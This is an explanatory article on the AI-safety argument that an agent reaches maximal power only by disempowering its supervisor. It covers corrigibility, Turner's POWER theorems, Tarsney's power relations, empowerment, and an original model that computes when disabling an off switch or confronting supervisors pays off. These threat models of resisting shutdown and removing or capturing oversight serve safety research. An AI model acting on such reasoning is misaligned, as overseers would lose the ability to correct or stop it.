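# Disempowering Supervisors as a Route to Maximal Power

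## The argument and where it comes from

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Many agents work under a supervisor, a person or group that can stop, correct or redirect them. According to one argument in AI safety, a supervised agent can reach maximal power only if its supervisor loses the ability to intervene. The argument grew out of work, from 2007 onward, on means that are useful for almost any goal, and it matters to anyone who hopes to build very capable agents that still accept correction.

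A chess robot that Omohundro (2009) described in *AGI-08 Talk*, at a workshop of AI researchers in Memphis, illustrates the argument. The robot's goal is to play chess, and its owner can unplug it. Some actions, such as studying old games, would improve its chess and bother nobody, but the owner would not tolerate others. Omohundro predicted that a badly designed robot would break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources. The robot cannot count on running on thousands of stolen computers while its owner is watching and can unplug it.

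The general argument has five steps:

1. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.
2. A supervisor with an effective check on an agent would block or change some of those outcomes.
3. Maximal power includes the ability to bring about the outcomes that the supervisor would block.
4. The supervisor will not give way unprompted.
5. So the agent reaches maximal power only if the check ends.

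A supervisor has an effective check if they can intervene in a way that would change what happens. The ability to unplug a robot is not an effective check if the robot has a hidden battery. Disempowering a supervisor means ending or weakening the check by any means. Removal takes away the supervisor's ability to intervene, as when the robot locks its owner out of the room with the socket. Capture leaves that ability intact but influences the supervisor's decisions, as when the robot hides stolen computers from its owner.

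Whether a supervisor blocks any outcomes depends on what the supervisor would allow, as well as on their control of the plug. An owner who would let the robot do anything has an effective check but blocks no outcomes. The premise that the supervisor will not give way unprompted excludes owners who lose interest or come to approve of the robot's plans on their own. In those cases the robot gains the missing outcomes without disempowering anyone. The conclusion also does not specify who ends the check. A court could order the owner to hand over the key, which would give the robot more power without any action on its part.

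### Requiring power, seeking it and forgoing it

The five steps concern what maximal power requires. Two claims often made alongside them need separate support: that capable agents would seek maximal power, and that corrigible agents must forgo it. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown and correction without resisting them or manipulating the people who decide on them. The chess robot might need its owner out of the way to gain total control and still have no use for it. If its goal is to win one tournament on Saturday, it may do best to leave the plug alone. Corrigible agents must forgo maximal power only as long as somebody keeps a check on them and would use it. A corrigible agent will not remove that check itself, but its supervisor might give it up.

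The argument also depends heavily on the word "maximal", since an agent can gain a great deal of power under supervision. The owner can buy the robot faster hardware, give it a budget or connect it to the internet. Each widens the range of outcomes the robot can bring about, and the owner can still unplug it. If the owner objects to one outcome in a thousand, the robot can still bring about the other 999. It does not follow that an agent must disempower its supervisor to become more powerful than it is now.

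Things change only at the highest level of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines "absolute power" as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent lacks absolute power if even one outcome is blocked, or if there is even a small chance that the supervisor will notice and step in. Tarsney also finds that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, so the claim that agents pursue power may be of little use for predicting ordinary choices. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

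### Goals as reward functions

Much of the formal work on these questions uses Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model of an environment as a set of states, the actions available in them, and the chances that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state and so represents a goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most expected reward possible. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ per step, so that an optimal policy maximizes the expected value of

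R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward function and sₜ is the state at step t.

A small version of the chess robot example shows how resistance to shutdown can result from this arithmetic. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at the board and 0 for every step spent switched off. If nobody can unplug the robot, its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the owner permanently unplugs it with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected total falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. If the robot can instead spend its first step hiding the plug, with no reward for that step, and then play undisturbed, its total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is therefore to hide the plug, even though the calculation includes no fear of death or dislike of the owner. If the rewards were reversed, with 1 for being off and 0 for playing,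 the optimal policy would not hide the plug.

This model represents the owner only as a probability of 0.1. It leaves out what the owner wants and what the owner could otherwise have done, so it can show that the robot avoids shutdown but not how much power the owner loses.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted to rule out agents like the robot that hides its plug. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. Such a system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

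To make the problem small enough to analyze, Soares and colleagues gave the agent a shutdown button and asked what utility function it should have. (A utility function scores outcomes in much the way that a reward function scores states.) They listed five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
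3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause others to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the normal goal that its programmers gave it.

The ban on incentives to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed covers both removal and capture. Soares and colleagues write that a sufficiently intelligent agent could disable the shutdown code, physically block the button or psychologically manipulate the programmers into leaving it alone. It could also build new agents without buttons, which the fourth desideratum addresses. An agent that met all five desiderata would have no incentive to end its supervisor's check in any of these ways. If the five-step argument is sound, that agent would stay short of maximal power for as long as the supervisor held firm.

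Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met the whole list. A decade later, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward function can do so across a certain class of environments. These environments contain a shutdown action, an action that lets the agent tamper with its own rewards, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as gains. The proof does not rule out designs that keep several goals separate and rank them, and Nayebi proposes one.

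### From chess robots to a conjecture about catastrophe

The idea that an agent has reason to prevent its own shutdown is older than this use of the word "corrigible". Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection, protecting the utility function from modification, and acquiring resources. A chess-playing robot can't play chess when it is off, so almost anything that keeps it running is an improvement by its own scoring. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends, and that some adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted against it.

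In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its best-known philosophical statement, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he noted that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without anyone calling that a drive.

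Bostrom comes close to the five-step argument in his conclusion. He writes that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. He adds in a footnote that humans might be such threats. But he also warns that an agent facing others of similar strength may have quite different reasons, in ways that were not yet well understood. Tarsney points out that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Bostrom's or Omohundro's work, and that later researchers made it central.

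Bostrom's thesis also moves from "this would help with many goals" to "many agents will pursue this", a step that the five-step argument doesn't use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes these two claims from a stronger one, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This example bears on what agents will seek. It doesn't affect the claim about what maximal power requires, because a person who decides not to rob a bank still goes without the money.

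In 2020 the AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that goals not aligned with human interests tend to have optimal policies that lead to catastrophe because of incentives to gain power. Turner defined a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. He based the conjecture on two subclaims. The first is that as long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve much of what they value, so no catastrophe has happened. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control away only as a way to gain power for its own goal.

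Turner allowed for exceptions. A goal that makes doing nothing the only optimal policy is unaligned but harmless, and an agent with a basic goal of hurting people would cause a catastrophe for a different reason. He later added a warning that the discussion treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception about how training works. The conjecture is stronger than the five-step argument because it is about what optimal policies tend to do for most unaligned goals, whereas the five steps require only one supervisor who would object to something.

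Turner's mathematical work with others supports part of the conjecture. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments where shutdown is possible, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They inferred that agents optimizing such reward functions would generally stop their designers from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also conjectured that agents who care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. But they wrote that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" policies that seek power tend to disempower others in the same environment.

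That admission points to a real gap, because the theorems describe one agent and its surroundings, and any people are part of the surroundings, like the owner who appeared only as a probability of 0.1. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, addressed it with an informal argument. Resources are finite, so agents with misspecified goals would compete with people for them, and an agent smarter than any human would have prepared for the off switch, since a human had already thought of using it. This is plausible, but it does not prove what people would lose. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds the same gap in the wider debate, most of which has tried to show that AI systems might gain vast power and has comparatively neglected the further claim that humans would lose theirs as a result.

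Some later experiments do include a second party. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulated grids in which an assistant helps a user while a bystander shares the space. In one setup, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appears in that corner, so the assistant learns to leave the box where it is, and the bystander stays powerless. The harm was worse when the assistant reasoned directly about the user's goal than when it tried to maximize the user's control over future states, because that control extended to the corner. So an agent can leave someone disempowered without gaining any power for itself, because that person's options have no bearing on its task.

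## What power is and what its maximum would be

Whether an agent has maximal power depends on the definition of power. Turner and colleagues measure how well an agent could do on average across many goals. Tarsney compares the sets of prospects an agent can choose from. An older line of research on organisms and robots measures how much an agent's actions can affect its later observations. A robot with a flat battery has little power under all three definitions, but the maximum differs between them.

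### POWER: how well an agent could do, averaged over goals

Turner and colleagues start from a view with a long record in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. With reward functions standing for goals, their measure, which they write as POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.
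- R is a reward function picked at random from D, a probability distribution over possible goals. R(s) is the reward for the present state.
- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, meaning the most expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from s when R is the goal.
- E is the average over the reward functions in D, weighted by their probability.

The agent collects R(s), the reward for its current state, whatever it does next. Because that reward doesn't reflect control over the future, Turner and colleagues subtract it. They also rescale the result, because total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that receives 1/2 at every step forever has a total of 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although it has the same control in both cases. After the subtraction and rescaling, both totals become 1/2. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, starting from the next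 step, with earlier steps counting for more.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A chess robot that is off for good stays in one state and gets the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the robot's POWER is 1/2. Now suppose the robot is at the board and cannot switch itself off, but can settle either there or at its charger. The optimal policy settles in whichever state has the higher reward, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. With γ at 0.9, the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 6, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 2/3. If the robot had to return to the board after every step at the charger, its POWER would fall to about 0.59, because it could be at the charger only half the time.

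Turner and colleagues also proved that POWER has an upper bound of E[max R], the average reward of the best state in the environment. No policy can do better than occupying the best state at every step. An agent reaches the bound if it can move to any state in one step with certainty and can stay in any of them. For n states with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the bound is n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three states and 1000/1001 for a thousand.

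These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If the goals in D reward only two particular states, access to those two is enough. But with uniform rewards and γ below 1, the agent must meet all the conditions, since any state might be the best one and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching it.

### The choice of goals changes the ranking

POWER is defined relative to a distribution of goals, so changing the distribution can reverse the ranking of states. Suppose D contains a single reward function, which gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. The off state then has a POWER of 1, the upper bound, and the robot at the board has a POWER of 0 because it cannot switch itself off. If it could do so in one step, its POWER would also be 1. If it needed two steps, its POWER would be γ, or 0.9.

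Turner and colleagues address this by comparing states across all the ways of shuffling rewards among states. In the example, the reward of 1 could belong to the off state, the board or the charger. The off state has more POWER in the first case, and the board has more in the other two. They proved that, in general, if one state offers a copy of all the useful options available at another, plus more, the first has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the shuffles of any bounded distribution. This comparison gives every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers do not pick goals that way, so a majority of shuffles does not imply a high probability in practice.

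POWER also assumes that the agent would find the optimal policy for each goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but it can reach two of them only through a couple of actions hidden among an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly distributed and there is no discounting, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows everything scores 5/6. Under this definition, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change.

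### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney looks for a notion of power that does not depend on a particular distribution of goals. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives every outcome a probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. At any point in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, including those it gets by randomizing between plans. More power means a larger set, and Tarsney gives four senses of "larger".

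A chess game illustrates them. A lottery here lists the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, in that order.

Under the *inclusion* criterion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A robot that can force a draw or lose on purpose gains power in this sense if it also becomes able to force a win. Tarsney argues that survival usually gives more power in this sense too, since a robot that is still running can choose to do nothing, with much the same results as being off.

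*Interiority* requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose a robot is stuck with probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for three outcomes, and a better position would let it raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Whatever it prefers, it does better in that position. By contrast, a robot that prefers draws and can already force one gains nothing from also being able to force a win.

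Inclusion cannot compare a certain loss with a free choice between a win and a draw, because neither set of outcomes contains the other. *Permuted inclusion* allows outcomes to be relabeled before the comparison. Relabeling "loss" as "win" in the first set gives a set that the second contains, so the free choice gives more power.

*Permuted interiority.* This combines relabeling with the requirement that the larger set extend further in every direction.

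Tarsney then asks which of these relations would help predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utilities are random. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, cover every region of possible utilities, and give zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. Such an agent is certain to choose more power in the sense of interiority, and more likely than not to choose more power in the sense of inclusion.

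Permuted inclusion guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less. Tarsney shows why with a choice between a fixed lottery, (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a flexible option that offers both (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), where the first two numbers are the probabilities of a win and a draw. If "win" and "draw" swap labels, the flexible option contains the fixed lottery and more. Yet every agent that prefers a win to a draw takes the fixed lottery, and every agent with the opposite preference takes the flexible option, so the two choices are equally likely.

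Permuted interiority breaks the tie. Suppose the flexible option also lets the agent start from (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and shift 1/12 of probability from any outcome to any other. For a robot that values a win at 1, a draw at 0.9 and a loss at 0, the fixed lottery is worth 0.80. Shifting 1/12 from a loss to a win makes the flexible option worth 0.87. Some agents that prefer a win to a draw now choose the flexible option, and no agents that prefer a draw stop choosing it.

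### Why no complete ranking works for every distribution of goals

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proved that for any ranking that covers every pair, some distribution of goals meets his conditions but makes a random agent more likely to choose the position it ranks as less powerful.

The proof works with three outcomes. In the "veto" position, the agent eliminates one outcome and faces equal chances of the other two. In the "boost" position, it chooses one outcome to receive probability 3/5, and the others get 1/5 each. The table gives the best expected utility two kinds of agent can achieve.

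| Agent's utilities | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A distribution of goals can meet Tarsney's conditions while putting almost all its probability close to the goals of hard-to-please agents, or close to those of easy-to-please agents. Hard-to-please agents will nearly always go against a ranking that puts veto first, and easy-to-please agents will nearly always go against one that puts boost first. A ranking that treats the two positions as equal fails for both kinds of agent.

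Numerical measures have the same problem. Tarsney considers one that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give each set. By this measure, veto scores about 0.69 and boost 0.65, but agents that are hard to please still choose boost. An average in the style of POWER, with independent uniform utilities, also favors veto, by 0.625 to 0.6. Such an average can rank every pair because it fixes the distribution of goals in advance, but its ranking need not hold for agents whose goals come from a different distribution.

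This limit does not apply to absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with probability 1 can produce every possible lottery over outcomes by randomizing. The set of lotteries available to it contains the set available from any other position, so no other position is better under any utility function. An agent may still be indifferent to absolute power, as with a robot that only wants to draw a game and can already force a draw.

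Near-absolute power keeps most of this advantage, which is why Tarsney expects it to tempt agents with very different goals. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and an agent can bring about any outcome with probability at least 0.99. Then no other position can be better for it by more than 0.01. But agents no longer all agree on the ranking, because one that cares only about winning would prefer a guaranteed win.

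### Empowerment: how much actions can affect observations

Measures of this kind predate the debate about AI agents seeking power. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) looked for something to guide an organism or robot that has no specific task. They noted that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Their general measure of options, empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions could send through the environment to its own sensors.

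Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out the mathematics. Let A be the agent's actions over the next n steps and S its sensor reading afterward. Then

empowerment = max I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) and H(S|A) are the uncertainty, in bits, about the reading before and after the actions are known. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

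If one button reliably turns a lamp on and another turns it off, an agent that can see the lamp has an empowerment of 1 bit. If each button lights the lamp half the time, the agent's empowerment is 0, because its choice makes no difference to what it sees. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. For a robot that senses only its location in a maze, that number is how many squares it could occupy after n steps.

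Turner and colleagues describe cases where empowerment and POWER disagree. In one, an agent's empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd and does not converge as n grows. In another, an agent moves to one of two rooms and then to one of two final states, where it stays. In a "locked" version, each room leads to only one final state, while in an "open" version, each room leads to both. At every horizon, the agent can reach two different states, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both versions. But only the open version lets it pick the better room and the better final state independently. With uniform rewards and γ at 0.5, its POWER is 2/3 in the open version and about 0.62 in the locked one.

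Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole paths might repair empowerment. It does in this example, where the locked version has two paths, or 1 bit, and the open version has four, or 2 bits. More fundamentally, empowerment takes no account of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this criticism in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and propose a measure of human power based on attaining goals. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that a person pursuing it would succeed, with a discount for delay. They raise each estimate to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2), add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to reliable success, so four goals with a probability of 1/2 each together count as much as one certain goal.

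A person can have a lot of influence and still be unable to attain any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example, using the version of empowerment that counts whole paths. A person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides which of the person's actions work. If the robot enables seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals and blocks everything else, the person has eight options at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, but no chance of attaining any goal. If the robot instead freezes the switches and enables the goals, the person can attain any of the four with certainty. But this leaves only 13 paths (four goals, each attainable at three different times, plus doing nothing), or 3.7 bits, so a robot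 that maximized the person's empowerment would enable the irrelevant switches.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this example to separate the two measures. They also compared them in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with goal attainment averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Under favorable conditions like these, empowerment is therefore a rough guide to what someone can achieve.

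### What "maximal" means

In a simple enough world, an agent can have maximal power under every definition at once. Suppose there are three states, all visible to the agent, and it can move to any of them in one step with certainty and stay there. With uniformly distributed rewards, its POWER is 3/4, the upper bound. It has absolute power over which state it ends up in. Its empowerment over one step is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, the maximum for three possible readings.

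In more complex environments, the maxima no longer coincide. With uniform rewards and γ below 1, an agent has maximal POWER only if it can reach every state quickly and stay in whichever one it chooses. Many environments have no state from which every other state is one step away, so "maximal" could also mean the highest POWER of any state in the environment, which may be well below the bound.

Absolute power involves no discounting and no distribution of goals, but whether an agent has it depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. A robot might have absolute power over whether it wins, draws or loses but none over which opening its opponent plays. Tarsney calls absolute power an idealization, and arguably an impossible one if outcomes are divided finely enough. Several agents can each have absolute power if each would defer to the others.

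An agent has maximal empowerment over a given number of steps when it has complete control over its own sensor readings. A robot that could put any image on a screen in front of its camera would have maximal empowerment, even if it controlled nothing else. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, an agent has maximal power when it is certain to attain every goal on a list, so the maximum depends on who chooses the goals.

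These differences affect the third step of the argument about supervisors, that maximal power includes the ability to bring about the outcomes a supervisor would block. For absolute power, this is true by definition if the blocked outcomes count as separate outcomes. For POWER, it depends on the goals in D. If none of them ever makes a blocked state the best one, an agent can reach the upper bound without access to that state. With uniform rewards the step holds, but access to a blocked state can add very little power. If an agent can move at once to 999 of 1,000 states and stay there, its POWER is 0.999. Access to the last state would raise its POWER to about 0.999001 and its empowerment by about 0.0014 bits. But for an agent whose only goal is that last state, access would change certain failure into certain success.

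## How a supervisor changes what an agent can do

The owner's responses to the chess robot's actions determine which outcomes the robot can reach. Measuring how much power the owner takes away from the robot therefore requires a model of how the owner would respond to each thing the robot might do.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds such responses to a Markov decision process. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) A rule takes the agent's policy and current state and gives the probability that each action actually happens, so the action that occurs may differ from the one the agent selects. In a simple case, the supervisor has a list of permitted actions. Suppose a robot would study old games with probability 0.5, break into a computer with probability 0.3 and do nothing with probability 0.2. If the owner forbids the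 break-in, its probability drops to 0 and the others scale up to about 0.71 and 0.29. The same kind of rule can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy before letting it proceed.

The same approach works for measuring power. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, holds everyone else's strategy fixed and averages, across an agent's possible goals, the best reward it could get. On a team project, for example, a member has the most power if the others carry out any order, and the least if they sabotage whatever that member wants. Usually the others have goals of their own, and the member's power falls somewhere in between. Turner, who mentored the research project, wrote in a comment that he had first considered assuming the worst case, in which everyone else works against any goal the agent might have, but came to think that the relevant question is what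 the others would actually do. When one of the others is a supervisor, the question becomes which outcomes the supervisor would block.

### A model with nine outcomes

The model below applies this approach to supervision. The model and its figures are an original illustration and do not come from a published paper.

An agent makes one move, to one of nine final outcomes, and stays there. Each outcome's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a separate state whose reward is drawn the same way, but the agent cannot enter it on its own. An agent that can reach k outcomes gets the best of k draws, so its POWER (its average success across possible goals) is k/(k + 1). An agent that is shut down has no choices left and has a POWER of 0.50, so only POWER above 0.50 reflects control.

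Without a supervisor, the agent can reach all nine outcomes and has a POWER of 0.90. If a supervisor permits only four of them and stops any other move before it takes effect, the agent chooses from those four, and its POWER falls to 0.80.

Another supervisor ignores the agent's choice and shuts it down at random a fifth of the time. The agent's POWER is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. This is close to the figure for the supervisor with the list, but the two supervisors restrict the agent very differently. Under random shutdown, the agent can reach any outcome with probability 0.8, whereas the list lets it reach four outcomes with certainty and blocks the other five. If the agent values a single outcome at 1 and everything else at 0, its expected reward under random shutdown is 0.8. Under the list, its reward is 1 if that outcome is allowed and 0 if it is blocked, which averages 4/9,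 or about 0.44, over the nine possible choices of that outcome.

The 0.80 figure also assumes that the supervisor's objections are unrelated to the agent's goal. Suppose the supervisor still permits four outcomes but chooses them with that goal in mind. If it blocks the five outcomes the agent values least, the agent's POWER stays at 0.90. If it blocks the five the agent values most, the best remaining outcome is the fourth-lowest of nine draws, which averages 0.40 and is worse than being shut down.

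*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) examines restrictions that do not make an agent worse off in this sense. In that paper, a supervisor is a rule that disables certain actions while the agent learns, and it is "optimality-preserving" if it does not interfere with finding the best policy. In the nine-outcome model, a list of permitted outcomes chosen without regard to the agent's goal includes the agent's favorite outcome with probability 4/9. When the favorite is on the list, the supervisor makes no difference to how well the agent does.

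A supervisor who would permit all nine outcomes leaves the agent's POWER at 0.90, even if they watch it constantly and have a working off switch. A supervisor therefore limits an agent through what they would do, not by merely being present.

### When an attempt at removal raises power

Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Suppose an agent limited to four outcomes can try to disable its off switch. Success gives it all nine outcomes, and failure ends in shutdown. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent's expected POWER is

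0.90p + 0.50(1 − p)

This exceeds 0.80 only if p is greater than 0.75. Under supervision, the agent already has 0.30 of the 0.40 difference between no control and full control. Trying to remove the supervisor risks that 0.30 to gain the remaining 0.10.

The more a supervisor permits, the surer of success the agent has to be:

| Outcomes permitted | POWER under supervision | Chance of success above which an attempt raises expected POWER |
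|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 97% |
| 9 | 0.90 | None: removal adds nothing |

These thresholds also depend on the penalty for failure. If a failed attempt left the agent with its four permitted outcomes, any chance of success would raise its expected POWER.

An agent that knows its own goal would use different thresholds. Suppose its best permitted outcome is worth 0.7, the best of all nine is worth 0.95 and shutdown is worth 0.5. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 44%. If those values are 0.85, 0.9 and 0.2, the chance has to be above 93%. An agent whose favorite outcome is already permitted has no reason to take the risk.

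Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about risk in general. If a position would expand an agent's choices in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes would accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it. If the position only adds some choices, the agent may or may not accept a risk. In the nine-outcome model, removing the supervisor only adds some choices, since the agent can already reach each of the four permitted outcomes with certainty.

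*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives an agent the same choice as the robot that could hide its plug, but adds a one-time penalty for confronting its supervisors, which ends the risk of shutdown. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence.) If the reward is 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, the agent can expect a total of about 50 if it stays under supervision and 99, minus the penalty, if it confronts its supervisors immediately. Confronting them gives the higher total unless the penalty exceeds about 49 steps' worth of reward.

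With a discount factor of 0.9, the same formulas give 9.2 for staying and 9.0 for confronting, so the agent would do better to stay even if confronting carried no added penalty. The agent gives up one step's reward to confront its supervisors, and it doesn't value the distant future enough to make up for that. Saklakov also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown with no further reward, even the more patient agent would need a chance of success above 51% to prefer confronting.

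### Supervisors who add options

Supervisors often make outcomes possible as well as blocking them. The chess robot's owner pays for electricity, replaces worn parts and enters the robot in tournaments.

Suppose six of the nine outcomes need the supervisor's help. The supervisor still permits four outcomes and gives any help they require, so the agent's POWER is 0.80. Removing the supervisor would leave the agent with only the three outcomes it can reach alone, lowering its POWER to 0.75 even if removal is certain to succeed. If the supervisor permitted all nine and gave any help they required, removal would lower the agent's POWER from 0.90 to 0.75.

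The result changes as the agent becomes more self-sufficient. If five outcomes need help, an agent limited to four has a POWER of 0.80 with or without the supervisor. If only four need help, removing the supervisor leaves five outcomes and raises the agent's POWER to 0.83. Help gives the agent a reason to keep its supervisor only if that help would stop when the supervisor lost control. If a power station's staff would work for anyone who paid them, their help gives the agent no such reason.

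*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how this kind of dependence might change over time through natural selection among AI lineages. The model does not assume that any system reasons about its supervisors. Copies of the same AI share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many of them at once. People then decide which systems to restore. If they prefer those that have benefited them, selection can favor lineages that spend some resources helping people. These lineages grow more slowly in normal times but recover better from failures.

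This advantage disappears if people too often misidentify which systems helped them, or if AI systems can restore themselves well enough. According to Lo and Zhao, the dependence can weaken if AI lineages invest in their own means of recovery, or if they become so numerous that the limited supply of human help makes little difference to each. As long as AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, a decline in the human population also weakens them, which in the model keeps them from driving human numbers to zero. Both models therefore suggest that being useful to an agent gives a supervisor some protection, but only while the agent has no substitute.

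### Holding the ability to remove and using it

The calculations so far don't account for whether the supervisor is still in charge at the end, which an agent might care about. For example, winning a tournament under its owner's supervision is a different outcome for the robot from winning after locking the owner out.

Suppose again that no outcome needs the supervisor's help, but that an outcome reached with the supervisor in charge counts as a different world from the same outcome reached without the supervisor. There are nine worlds without the supervisor, one for each outcome, and four with the supervisor in charge, one for each permitted outcome. The other five outcomes cannot occur with the supervisor in charge, because the supervisor would block them. An agent that can remove its supervisor whenever it wants, with no risk of failure, can choose among all 13 worlds, so its POWER is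 13/14, or about 0.93. If it then removes the supervisor irreversibly, nine worlds remain and its POWER falls to 0.90.

The agent has the most power while it can remove its supervisor but has not yet done so. If removal were reversible, the agent could remove the supervisor and still keep all 13 options. Removal reduces the agent's power more when the supervisor is useful. If six of the nine outcomes need the supervisor's help, the agent has seven options before removal (a POWER of 0.88) and three afterward (0.75). If worlds with the supervisor in charge don't count as distinct, and no outcome needs the supervisor's help, the agent's POWER is 0.90 both before and after removal.

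This agent can disable the off switch before anyone presses it, so the switch works only if the agent allows it. The agent disempowered its supervisor when it acquired this ability, even though the switch is intact and the supervisor may have noticed nothing. A robot that has obeyed its owner for years might be under control, or it might obey only because it prefers one of the four permitted outcomes.

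In supervisory control, an action is "controllable" if the supervisor can disable it. A supervisor keeps a fully effective check on an agent only if removing the supervisor is itself a controllable action. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* assumes that the agent always complies when the supervisor disables an action, which may not hold for an agent that can disempower its supervisor.

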